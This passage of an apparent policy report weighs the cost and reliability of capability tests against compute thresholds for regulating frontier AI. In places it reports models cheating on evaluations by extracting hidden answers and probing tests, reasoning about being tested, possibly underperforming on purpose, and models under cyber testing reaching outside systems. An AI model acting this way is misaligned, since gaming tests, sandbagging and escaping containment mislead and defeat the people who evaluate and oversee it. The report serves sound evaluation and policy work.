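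The paper doesn't state a budget, but the volunteers' time gives a lower limit on the cost. They attended 37 sessions on average, or about 22,600 hours in total. At an assumed $15 an hour, their pay would be about $340,000, excluding the laboratory, materials and staff. A trial of 700 people would cost over four times as much in pay alone.

| Test | Published cost | People and time | Access to the model | Not published |
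|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent tasks | Median of about $800 for eight benchmarks; over $2,200 for one costly benchmark | Up to a week of setup per benchmark; hours to weeks to run | Ordinary paid access, once the model is public | Staff time for checking logs |
| Cyber range | None, but up to 1 billion tokens for ten attempts | 20 hours for a human to finish the same attack | Before release, if the result decides duties at release | The bill, the staff and the cost of building the range |
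| Expert testing | Over $150,000 for METR's timings; an assumed $1,200 to grade one paper | 4 to 16 hours' preparation per specialist | Preferably a version without safeguards | Red-teamers' fees and hours |
| Human trial | None | 153 volunteers, eight weeks in the laboratory, six months to publication | Models without safety classifiers, for the whole trial | The budget and the time spent on design and recruitment |

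### Why a negative result costs more

A model may fail a test only because of poor elicitation, so a tester has to fund more attempts, larger budgets and better scaffolds before concluding that the model lacks a capability.

The number of attempts is the easiest part of the cost to calculate. If a model succeeds with probability p, the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n. A model that succeeds one time in ten will fail ten times in a row 35% of the time. After ten failures and no successes, a tester can say with 95% confidence only that the model succeeds less than about 26% of the time. Lowering that limit to 5% takes 59 failures in a row, and lowering it to 1% takes 299. At $300 an attempt, 10, 59 and 299 attempts cost $3,000, $17,700 and $89,700. A model that succeeds a third of the time would take three attempts on average to succeed once, which would cost $900.

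Adamczewski and Bloom's mathematics test, a project of Epoch AI, contains 68 conjectures, mostly posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, that nobody had resolved as of August 2026. Models must write their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Five models each got one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and the others solved none.

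The testers then gave Astra more attempts, many with larger budgets, and it solved three more problems. One solution cost $363 and another $617, and each came in only one of three attempts, so a single attempt with the original limit would probably have missed both. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) puts the cost of all the attempts at over $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run. The 14 successful attempts cost about $4,600 in total, so about 98% of the money went to failed attempts, including 172 at problems Astra never solved.

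Even the price of the benchmark run is uncertain. OpenAI hadn't published Astra's prices, so the testers' software priced tokens at an older model's rate. Astra turned out to cost about twice as much, so attempts that appeared to stop at $300 had used $545 to $572. About 65 attempts reached that limit, for a total of more than $35,000. The $20,000 figure matches the planned budget of 68 attempts at $300 each. Reviewers of any unreleased model will face this problem, and *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) warns that the reported costs of agents may not reflect the expense of a full benchmark run even for models already on sale.

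A negative result can also go out of date quickly. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) results page, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October, many of them in a batch of proofs that OpenAI released that month. Mythos Preview couldn't complete Cooling Tower, AISI's second range, but AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the same model completed it in three of ten attempts. If a law exempts a model because it failed a test, someone has to decide how much further training the developer can do before the exemption lapses.

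Spending more usually improves elicitation. AISI found that models kept making progress on its ranges up to the 100-million-token limit, and *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (Willison, 2026) relays the observation that results improved with each extra token, and so with each extra dollar. AISI limits its shorter cyber tasks to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time, and it acknowledges that this understates what they can do. But money alone isn't enough. Kapoor and colleagues found that making a model reason for longer lowered its accuracy in most of their runs. One benchmark's instruction not to guess also led some models to withhold answers after they had found the right information.

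A model may also detect that it is being tested and deliberately underperform. Testers can look for signs of this in the model's written reasoning, if the developer shares it. In its June 2026 review of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) saw the model reason about the test environment. METR thinks a test before release can't establish whether a model has learned to hide its behaviour, because that would take deep access to the developer's internal systems. To rule out hidden behaviour, a regulator would have to pay for a much longer and more intrusive review.

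### One model on both sides of a line

METR's main measure is the time horizon, which is how long a human expert would need for a task that a model has an even chance of completing. This might appeal to lawmakers as a capability trigger because it is a single number in familiar units.

When METR tested Sol on its software tasks, the model often cheated. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer, and elsewhere it used its intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden tests were checking. METR detected more cheating than it had with any other public model it had tested on the same scaffold. The result therefore depended on how METR scored those attempts:

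- Counting them as failures, METR's usual method, gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours.
- Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.
- Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours.

Suppose a law covered every model with a time horizon above 20 hours. Sol would not be covered under the first method but would be under the other two, and even the first method's interval extends well past 20 hours. The law could specify a method, but each has a defect. If cheating counts as failure, a model that cheats more scores lower and is less likely to be covered. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do, although getting around a test does take some hacking skill. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating removed several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

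METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It judged from OpenAI's other benchmark scores and the general trend that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models and did not reach the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety policy. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* placed the 11.3-hour figure about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. Expert judgement like this can support a safety decision, but it is a poor way to settle a dispute with a developer that denies its model is covered.

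Cheating added to the uncertainty in METR's time-horizon estimates, which was already large. METR's earlier review of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max gave a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes, so the top was almost five times the bottom. For Sol, the ratio was eight with the usual method and nearly 900 when METR left out the cheating. METR needs long tasks to measure strong models, but they are scarce. Its January 2026 test suite had 228 tasks, of which 31 would take a person eight hours or more. METR (2026) had measured human times for only five of those 31 and relied on estimates for most of the others.

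The Sol review also shows what access a tester needs. OpenAI provided the finished model, a "railfree" version, the model's raw reasoning, a setup guide, and answers to METR's questions about its safety claims. In return, METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the published review. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but that OpenAI could have blocked any that relied on confidential information. A regulator would need a legal right to the same access, without the developer being able to block its conclusions.

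### Keeping the model contained

In cyber evaluations, testers ask a model to attack computers, so they have to contain its attacks to the ones they chose. In several incidents in 2026, models under test reached outside systems, and some external evaluations halted as a result. Containment used to be a minor item in a review's budget, but testers now have to treat it as a significant cost.

Adamczewski and Bloom's setup is a fairly strict example. The model works in one isolated environment, a second one checks its proof, and neither has a network connection. Only the text of the proof passes between them. The isolation also stops the model from looking up answers, but it removes tools the model would normally have, so the testers supplied an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers. Without the library, a failure might have reflected the missing papers rather than the model's ability.

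A cyber range is harder to seal, because the model needs a network to attack. Somebody has to confirm that the simulated network has no route to the outside, and then watch the model's attempts, some of which run for many hours. There seems to be no published price for this work. If two engineers spent a month on it at $5,000 a week each, it would add $40,000 to the review, probably more than the tokens would cost.

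The biology trial had a physical version of the same problem. Hong and colleagues chose a harmless virus and unrelated materials for each task so that nobody learned to make anything dangerous. This made the trial less realistic, because volunteers never carried out the whole process from start to finish.

When a developer or regulator suspends testing after an incident, the halt causes delay as well as expense. No one can determine whether the model meets a capability trigger until testing resumes, so the law has to specify whether an untested model is covered in the meantime. If it isn't, the developer benefits from the delay, and if it is, the developer has to meet obligations because of a problem the tester may have caused. A compute trigger avoids this because counting operations can't cause such an incident.

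### Building a test and running it

A review has a fixed cost, for building the test, and a cost that recurs with each model. METR's $150,000 for human timings is a fixed cost. It adds $15,000 to each review if spread over 10 models and $3,000 if spread over 50. Writing the tasks, building a cyber range and setting up the software are also fixed costs. Model access, expert grading, red-teaming and log-checking are recurring costs.

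This makes in-depth testing look cheaper per model the more models it covers, but only until the test becomes too easy. AISI's short-format cyber tasks take an expert up to 12 hours. Mythos Preview completed all six of those longer than eight hours on every attempt, even with the 2.5-million-token limit, so they can no longer measure differences between models at that level. AISI is now building new ranges with active defences. METR (2026) reported in February that it had to build much longer tasks because most of the original ones took people eight hours or less. The fixed cost therefore recurs every year or so. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) recommends that lawmakers leave room to replace the metric behind a threshold as well as its value.

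Automation is making some reviews cheaper. *EarlyEval* describes a method that predicts from the first part of an attempt whether the agent will succeed, then stops the attempt early. On three benchmarks, it substantially cut the number of steps and tokens while leaving the agents' scores and rankings nearly unchanged. Its weakness for screening is that it may stop a model that would have succeeded late, in a way earlier agents did not, and a regulator wants to catch such models. *PaperBench* found that an AI grader cost hundreds of dollars less per paper than a human expert, and that a smaller model graded about as well as a larger one for a tenth of the price. In mathematics, Lean removes the need for graders.

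Longer tasks raise the cost of a review, and the main expense may be timing people on the tasks rather than running the model. An analysis from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimates that frontier models complete tasks at the limit of their time horizon for about 3% of what a human would cost, and that this share has not risen as the tasks have grown longer. At that rate, a task that takes a professional 40 hours at $100 an hour costs $4,000 for a person to attempt and about $120 for the model. If people fail as often as they did in METR's earlier timings, each successful human timing costs about $6,400.

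Testers can save that money by estimating how long a task would take, as METR does for most of its longest tasks and AISI does for nearly two-thirds of its short cyber tasks. But a wrong estimate shifts the measured time horizon and could put a model on the wrong side of a legal threshold. Skilled staff are also scarce. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that limited capacity delays some of its measurements and leaves some models unmeasured. A regulator applying a capability trigger can't skip models as a voluntary evaluator can.

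## Cheaper capability tests built from benchmarks

Developers run most new models through a few standard benchmarks before release, and the simpler tests cost very little. If a regulator could use those scores to decide which models the law covers, a capability trigger might cost about as much as counting compute. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that the EU's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, called training compute an "imperfect proxy" and was looking for alternatives that are easy to assess.

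Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) developed a basket of benchmarks for the Joint Research Centre in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*. The AI Act defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models.

### From benchmark scores to one number

Hobbhahn and colleagues would choose public benchmarks that researchers already use widely and that test different abilities. As a rule of thumb, they consider a benchmark too expensive if it costs more than $1,000 in model access or takes one skilled person more than three days to set up and run. In that case, the regulator should select a subset of it. They suggest six:

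- MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten answers to choose from
- GPQA-diamond, science questions that can take an expert over half an hour
- MATH level 5, the hardest problems in a set of mathematics questions
- HumanEval, short programming exercises
- 50 of the 500 software repair tasks in SWE-bench Verified
- a reduced version of MLE-Bench, which consists of machine-learning engineering tasks

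If all six benchmarks reached both limits, the basket would cost $6,000 in model access and take 18 days of work. At the $5,000 a week assumed earlier for compute paperwork, that work would cost $18,000. The total would be $24,000, compared with $20,000 for the paperwork. The actual cost should be well below $24,000, because free testing software includes most of these benchmarks and a developer has to set them up only once.

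The regulator also needs a table of scores for many models. For example, Hobbhahn and colleagues ran the first four benchmarks on 33 models and combined each model's four scores using principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the main pattern in a table of numbers.

Principal component analysis treats each model as a point in a space with one axis per benchmark. A model that does well on science questions usually does well on mathematics too, so the points form a stretched cloud. The first principal component is the direction in which the cloud is longest, and a model's score is its position along that direction. Each further component is the longest remaining direction at right angles to the earlier ones. Before the analysis, Hobbhahn and colleagues subtract each benchmark's average and divide by its standard deviation, so that benchmarks with widely spread scores don't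 dominate.

The first component accounted for 69% of the variation among the 33 models, the second 18% and the third 6%. If the four benchmarks had been unrelated, each component would have accounted for about 25%. Hobbhahn and colleagues interpret the first component as general capability and ignore the others. They build on an earlier study, which found that such components rise steadily with the logarithm of compute. A model's score on the first component therefore roughly measures its effective compute, and a tester can obtain it without seeing the developer's records.

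With each benchmark score written as a fraction, the formula is:

Score = 3.27G + 2.60P + 2.30M + 1.98H − 5.25

Here G stands for GPQA-diamond, P for MMLU-Pro, M for MATH level 5 and H for HumanEval.

Subtracting 5.25 gives the average model in the table a score of zero. GPQA-diamond has the largest weight because the models' scores on it were closest together, so each point counts for more. After standardisation, the four benchmarks contribute almost equally, between 23% and 26% each.

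For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the calculation is:

3.27 × 0.359 + 2.60 × 0.732 + 2.30 × 0.452 + 1.98 × 0.829 − 5.25 ≈ 0.51

The published score is 0.52, which differs slightly from the result of the formula above because the formula uses rounded weights. The regulator compares this score with that of a reference model to decide whether the model is covered. Hobbhahn and colleagues use OpenAI's GPT-4o as the reference, which scores 0.99, so Llama 3.1 405B would not be covered. A compute trigger at 10^25 FLOP would cover Llama 3.1 405B, since its training took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

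| Model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA-diamond | MATH level 5 | HumanEval | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 79.2% | 66.2% | 95.2% | 97.0% | 3.11 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 76.3% | 61.1% | 71.5% | 86.0% | 2.10 |
| GPT-4o (reference) | 73.5% | 43.9% | 47.6% | 90.2% | 0.99 |
| Mistral Large 2411 | 69.7% | 41.9% | 55.6% | 86.6% | 0.94 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 73.2% | 35.9% | 45.2% | 82.9% | 0.52 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 49.9% | 7.1% | 26.5% | 22.6% | −2.66 |

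The choice of reference model affects which models are covered far more than the benchmark weights do. Nine of the 33 models score at least as high as GPT-4o, but only two would be covered with OpenAI's o1-preview as the reference. Hobbhahn and colleagues call GPT-4o an arbitrary choice and leave the decision to the regulator, but suggest that OpenAI's o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 would have been more realistic by July 2025. They also offer a simpler version that weights the benchmarks equally. With GPT-4o as the reference, this version selects the same nine models from their table, and it is much easier to explain to a developer or a court.

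### Errors near the line and errors in the table

Mistral Large 2411 scores 0.05 below GPT-4o, a gap that another 1.6 percentage points on GPQA-diamond would close. Epoch AI's comparison of published GPQA-diamond scores with its own gives standard errors of 2 to 3.2 points, so chance alone could put Mistral Large above or below GPT-4o.

Hobbhahn and colleagues tested how sensitive the ranking is to errors of this kind. They added random noise with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points to every score and compared the old and new rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. Tau was 0.91, meaning that about 23 of the 528 pairs of models changed order. Removing any one benchmark had a similar effect. They conclude that the method is robust enough for practical purposes. That is fair for the ranking as a whole, but a legal trigger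 depends on the few models near the threshold, where small errors matter most.

Mistakes in running the tests distorted the results more than noise did. DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest open models of early 2025, ranked third from last because it kept running out of tokens before answering. Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, is listed at 73.3% on MATH level 5, slightly above o1-preview, but only 8.3% on MMLU-Pro. Hobbhahn and colleagues filled a few gaps in the table with estimates, which may explain the MATH score. They describe their work as a proof of concept with known failures. A regulator would have to check each row, because a faulty one affects the weights for every other model.

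### Stopping after an early failure

To save money, Hobbhahn and colleagues propose running the benchmarks in stages:

1. Run MMLU-Pro, and stop if the model scores below 65%.
2. Run GPQA-diamond and MATH level 5, and stop if it scores below 40% and 45% respectively.
3. Run the remaining benchmarks, including the two agent tests, and calculate the overall score.

They call the cut-offs illustrative and don't say whether a model stops at step 2 if it fails one of the tests or only if it fails both. When the stages are applied to their table, 19 of the 33 models stop at step 1. If failing one test is enough, another three stop at step 2 and 11 continue. If a model has to fail both, 13 continue. Either way, all nine models that match or beat GPT-4o reach the last step.

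Suppose each of the four simpler benchmarks costs $100 and each agent test costs the full $1,000. Running all six would cost $2,400 per model, or $79,200 for the 33 models. Testing in stages would cost $29,200 if 11 models continue and $33,400 if 13 do, about 60% less. The saving is larger when most models are weak. If a regulator screened 200 models and 190 stopped at step 1, it would pay $43,000 instead of $480,000.

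If testing stops early, however, a wrong first result becomes final. The tester who let DeepSeek-R1 run out of tokens would have exempted it after MMLU-Pro, without seeing its equally suspicious results on the other tests. If a developer's largest model scores unexpectedly low, the test should be run again before the regulator accepts the score.

### General ability and dangerous ability

The six benchmarks measure general ability and include no dangerous tasks, on the assumption that more capable models are more likely to have dangerous abilities. Vanschoren (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, accepts that general and dangerous abilities are strongly related but warns that a model below the frontier could still help with a cyberattack or a nuclear attack. In their joint proposal, Vanschoren, Hobbhahn and Hovy also say that adding coding benchmarks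 to an assessment of biological abilities would not be effective.

An average also hides strengths in particular areas. *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), from the testing company Artificial Analysis, reports that Astra and Fable 5.1 both score 53 on the company's Intelligence Index, a commercial basket of benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench, in which a model works through a computer's command line, Astra completes 59% of the tasks and Fable 5.1 completes 52%. Astra leads OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, by 19 points on that test but does worse than Sol on a set of professional tasks. A regulator worried about hacking would learn more from the command-line test than from the index.

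A high general score can also overstate the danger. The Boston biology trial found no clear benefit from the best models of mid-2025, but the trial was small, so it is at most weak evidence against using general scores for biological risk.

Vanschoren suggests two-stage screening. Every model would first take the cheap basket of benchmarks, plus efficient new tests for harmful manipulation and loss of control. Models that score highly or are meant for sensitive uses, such as medical diagnosis, would then take targeted tests in areas such as hacking and biological weapons.

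The targeted tests are less mature than the general ones. Vanschoren considers cybersecurity testing fairly advanced but tests of manipulation and loss of control still at an early stage. Many safety benchmarks measure a model's willingness to do harm more than its ability. AI Luminate, for example, tests how well a model resists requests for dangerous material in 12 categories, and many models fail more than 10% of the time. A weak model with poor safeguards could fail often without being useful to an attacker. Training a strong model to refuse could let it pass, but someone who obtained a copy might be able to train the refusals away.

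### Leaked answers and faulty tests

A public benchmark is cheap because anyone can download it, and developers need access to assess their own models. But the questions may then end up in a model's training data. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-5 questioned three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) about each task for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for at least some tasks. Gemini recited a task's description and solution when given only the task's identification number.

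The tests were also faulty. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks (about 82). In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need, such as a function name the description never mentioned. In 18.8%, they checked for features missing from the description. On 23 February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended that other developers do the same. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page also labels the benchmark flawed.

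Leaked answers raise a model's score and could make a trigger cover a model it shouldn't, while faulty tests lower the score and could make the trigger miss a model it should cover. These errors don't cancel out, because their sizes vary between models. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, apparently helped by what it had seen in training.

Hobbhahn and colleagues allow for hidden tests run by the regulator, which would prevent most leaks. But the regulator would then need access to each model, and someone would have to write new questions and keep them secret. OpenAI recommends privately written tests but acknowledges that they take a lot of resources. Much of the saving from a benchmark basket comes from using public tests that developers run themselves.

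### Failing on purpose

Developers usually want high scores, which discourages them from understating their results. Epoch AI's comparison suggests that they report GPQA-diamond results honestly. For Claude Opus 4.1, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, the developers' figures were within two points of Epoch AI's own. But no legal duty depended on those scores. Once a high score brings extra obligations, a developer whose model scores just above the threshold has a reason to seek a lower score.

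Hobbhahn and colleagues offer several countermeasures:

- Developers may not train on the test questions, whether to raise or lower a score. Statistical analysis or whistleblowers could expose those who do.
- Detailed instructions fix how to run each test, including the wording style, the settings and the number of runs. For agent tests, they list the minimum tools a model should have.
- If the regulator gets a substantially better result with the method the developer claims to have used, the regulator's result counts.
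- A low score damages the developer's reputation, because customers use the same benchmarks to compare models.

The reputational deterrent is weaker than it appears, because a developer could, without lying, advertise results from its best setup and give the regulator results from the prescribed one. Rerunning the tests is a stronger check, and with the basket's cost limits the regulator could afford to do it for every model near the threshold.

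Testing in stages makes it easier for a developer to fail on purpose. To bring Gemini 1.5 Pro's overall score below GPT-4o's by lowering GPQA-diamond alone, its developer would have to cut that result by 34 points, from 61% to 27%. Under the staged procedure, a drop of about 11 points on MMLU-Pro would end the testing at step 1. A regulator could reduce this risk by running the full basket of benchmarks on some randomly chosen models.

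### How quickly a basket ages

A benchmark stops being useful when the top models all reach nearly the same score. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 benchmarks and rated 29 highly saturated, meaning that chance could explain much of the difference among the top five models. Of the benchmarks less than 24 months old, 42.9% were saturated. The exact counts are uncertain because many benchmarks changed category when the settings of the saturation measure changed. Larger tests held up better than smaller ones. Private tests held up no better than public ones, but only eight of the 60 were private.

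Even a hard benchmark can saturate within two years. Hobbhahn and colleagues chose GPQA-diamond as the usual "hard benchmark" and judged it clearly unsaturated in February 2025. Nineteen months later, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped it from the Intelligence Index because it was saturated.

Benchmark saturation among the best models matters less if the legal threshold is set below their scores. A 65% threshold on MMLU-Pro can still separate weak models from strong ones even if the best models all score about the same. But the AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so the threshold has to rise as those models improve. Hobbhahn and colleagues therefore recommend reviewing the benchmarks, the threshold and the test instructions every six months. A covered model could stop being covered when the threshold rises.

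Artificial Analysis has had to revise its index much more often. VentureBeat reported that version 4.0 dropped MMLU-Pro. In June, Artificial Analysis upgraded three tests and removed one, and a smaller update in August, mostly to the models that grade answers, raised scores slightly (Artificial Analysis, 2026). In early September, it dropped GPQA-diamond and added two tests of professional work. Days later, version 4.3 replaced another test and introduced harder command-line tasks. By November, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the index was at version 5.0.1 and contained none of the six benchmarks in the 2025 proposal.

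These changes altered both the scores and the order of the models:

| Model | Index at Astra's launch | Index v4.3 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 66 | 53 | −13 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 61 | 53 | −8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61 | 47 | −14 |

The earlier figures come from a statement by Artificial Analysis that Willison quoted. A law with a fixed line at 60 would have covered all three models at first and none a few days later, even though the models had not changed. Using a reference model avoids that problem because its score falls too, but it doesn't fix the change in the models' order. With Fable 5.1 as the reference, Astra would have gone from five points below the line to exactly on it.

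### Pricing the upkeep

Every six months, the regulator would have to run the revised basket on a new table of models. At the prices assumed above, testing 33 models would cost $79,200. A smaller table might be enough, since the ranking barely changed when Hobbhahn and colleagues removed 20 of the 33 models at random (average Kendall's tau of 0.98). Testing 13 models would cost $31,200, though a faulty row like DeepSeek-R1's would then have more influence on the weights.

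Checking the questions could cost more than running them. In OpenAI's audit, six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks. Those 828 reviews would have cost about $83,000, assuming each took an hour at $100 an hour. Creating SWE-bench Verified took three reviews of each of 1,699 candidate tasks, or about $510,000 at the same rate. If the regulator paid for an audit the size of OpenAI's with each update, yearly upkeep would be roughly $230,000 to $325,000, or about $4,600 to $6,500 per model if 50 models were tested a year. That is still well below the cost of documenting a training run. Writing private tests would cost extra.

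The $1,000 limit on each benchmark is also becoming harder to meet. Artificial Analysis runs each of the 66 tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0 three times, for 198 attempts. The index's average cost per task is $3.26 for Astra and $7.63 for Fable 5.1 at their highest settings. If the Terminal-Bench tasks cost no more than that, the benchmark would cost up to about $650 for Astra and $1,500 for Fable 5.1. The regulator could use fewer tasks, but smaller tests are less precise and, based on Akhtar and colleagues' evidence, saturate sooner.

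Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, propose a method they hope will stay relevant for about two years. It assesses four broad mental abilities, such as quantitative and logical reasoning, and grades test questions by how hard they are for people. In principle, the regulator could replace old questions with new ones of the same difficulty and keep the scale. But Burden and colleagues designed the method to decide whether a model is general-purpose, which is a lower bar than being among the most advanced.

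### What industry asked for

Some developers have asked for capability-based triggers from the start. Google (2023) told EU lawmakers that if the AI Act needed an extra tier for the strongest models, it should depend on evaluated performance rather than compute. Google wanted the evaluations chosen through voluntary codes or similar forums, which would have given industry a large say in which models the law covered.

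In 2025 another company made a similar request in *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a document in the German parliament's lobby register. The company calls capability evaluations the best metric but acknowledges that benchmarks can't yet provide legal certainty, because they saturate, change often and lack standard methods. It therefore asks for a capability test as an optional alternative to the compute threshold, and for a higher compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP in the meantime.

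If the developer can choose between the two tests, a model is covered only when it meets both triggers. That would reasonably spare developers of large but mediocre models, but it would also let a developer claim an exemption based on an error in either measurement. With GPT-4o as the reference, the developer of DeepSeek-R1 could have used its failed test run to claim an exemption, however much compute the training had taken.

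## How often training compute misclassifies a model

Counting a model's training compute takes little work, so the case for a compute trigger depends on how often it misclassifies models. Nobody seems to have published an error rate for any of the compute thresholds set in law. The evidence suggests that compute ranks models well when one developer trains them all in similar ways, but less well across developers, and that a fixed threshold becomes less accurate every year.

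### From compute to loss, capability and risk

A compute trigger relies on three relationships: compute with loss, loss with capabilities, and capabilities with risk. They differ a great deal in strength.

Compute predicts loss well. Erben and colleagues show 231 language models on one chart, and the larger training runs clearly reach lower loss.

Compute also predicts average benchmark scores fairly well if training methods stay the same. The blog post *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, by tmychow, tests this with eight Llama 3 models ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Meta released them over eight months in 2024, which left little time for better algorithms to affect the comparison. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which had about ten times the pre-training compute of GPT-4, scored at least as well as the Llama 3 trend predicted. Eight models from one company are a small sample,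 but the test does isolate the effect of compute.

Single abilities are much harder to predict from training compute. Erben and colleagues write that compute correlates weakly with average performance across many tasks and does not reliably predict performance on any one of them. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a model once needed about 34 billion parameters to get 80% right. Researchers later raised a 1.3-billion-parameter model's score from 45% to 68% by fine-tuning it on good synthetic data, which took about 2% of the original training compute. Heim and Koessler add that larger models did worse than smaller ones on some tasks, though on a few of these, even larger models did better again. A law aimed at hacking or biological weapons targets single abilities, which compute predicts least well.

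The relationship between capabilities and risk is the weakest, because risk also depends on attackers and society's defences. Greater capabilities reduce some risks, since a more accurate model makes fewer mistakes and is harder to trick. Heim and Koessler think it is currently impossible to tell whether greater capabilities increase or reduce risk overall.

The 2023 US order's lower threshold for biological models shows how training compute can misclassify a model. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) points out that a protein model called xTrimoPGLM exceeded the 10^23 threshold by a factor of six without appearing much riskier than its predecessors. She adds that the threshold applied only to models trained mainly on biological data, so a developer could easily avoid it by keeping that data below half of the total. Heim and Koessler are unsure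 whether compute thresholds suit specialised biology tools, because these tools depend more on data quality and need about 100 times less compute than general models.

The correlation between training compute and risk weakens with each intermediate step. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the correlation is 0.9 between compute and loss, 0.7 between loss and the relevant capability, and 0.5 between that capability and risk. If each quantity depends only on the one before it, the correlation between compute and risk is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.5, or about 0.32, so compute would explain only about a tenth of the variation in risk. Even so, a compute threshold can easily separate a model small enough to run on a phone from one of the largest in the world, because their training compute differs by a factor of thousands. Most errors will fall within a factor of ten or so of the threshold, where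 other differences between models outweigh compute.

### Small models that beat large ones

Hooker concludes that compute thresholds, as governments have set them, are shortsighted and likely to fail. Her main evidence is that small models often outperform much larger ones. Llama 3 8B easily outperforms Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion parameters, and Aya 23 8B easily outperforms BLOOM 176B with 4.5% of its parameters. On a public leaderboard of open models, the best score among models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. She attributes such gains to cleaner data, better fine-tuning and new model designs, which require little or no extra compute.

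These comparisons count only parameters, but training compute also depends on the amount of training text. A small model can make up much of the difference in compute by training on far more text, so the gap in FLOP may be narrower than the gap in size. The leaderboard is better evidence because its scores doubled while the size limit stayed the same.

Heim and Koessler reply that a compute threshold only has to pick out the models worth examining, so covering a large, weak model results in an unnecessary evaluation. Hooker also objects that a threshold treats two models with equal compute as equally risky even if only one has had safety training. The same reply applies, because the evaluation should reveal the difference.

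The reply is weaker for missed models, because nobody evaluates a small, capable model below the compute threshold. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* partly addresses this gap by limiting the threshold's purpose to catching dangerous abilities that no model yet has. It argues that these abilities will probably appear first in the models trained with the most compute, so a threshold near the top of the range should catch them when they emerge. It also objects that testing every new model would be a "death knell" for many startups.

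Hooker also complains that no government has explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26. Heim and Koessler offer a rationale after the fact. They estimate that the most advanced models in 2024 had used between 10^25 and 10^26 operations. A threshold of 10^26 therefore covers only models trained with more compute than any built by then, whose abilities are hardest to predict. A threshold of 10^25 also covers the leading models of 2024, in case they already show warning signs. This rationale explains the choice between the two numbers, but it doesn't show that risk rises sharply at either one.

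### Compute as a cost

In Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, AI policy writer Dean Ball compares compute thresholds with US banking law, which imposes stricter rules on banks with more capital. Those rules distort banks' behaviour, but banks still want to grow. Compute, by contrast, is an expense that developers would like to cut even without regulation. Ball argues that a compute threshold gives them another reason to cut it, and that the resulting models may be just as capable.

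Ball's examples date from early 2024. Cohere had released an open model that outperformed the original GPT-4 of a year earlier with about one-eighteenth of the parameters. Sakana AI, a Japanese company, had merged existing open models into one that scored higher than any of its components, which took very little new compute. (OpenAI has not published GPT-4's size, so the first comparison relies on outside estimates.)

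Heim and Koessler argue that, with the same design and training method, a developer can't use less compute without getting a weaker model. Better methods do reduce the compute needed, but Heim and Koessler count this as ordinary technical progress, which a regulator can allow for by adjusting the threshold. Erben and colleagues add that developers have tended to use these efficiency gains to train larger models instead of cutting their total compute.

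Both points can be true of different companies. The leading developers want the strongest model they can build, so they put the savings into a better model, which stays above the threshold. A company that only wants to match last year's best model will keep the savings, and its model may fall below the threshold. A compute threshold is therefore better at catching the leaders than the companies that follow them.

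### Reasoning, distillation and tools

In a 2025 post written with contributors to Google DeepMind's policy newsletter, Epoch AI argues that training compute was a reasonable proxy when EU lawmakers drafted the AI Act, because pre-training then accounted for 90% to 99% of it. Epoch AI gives three reasons why the proxy has since become less reliable.

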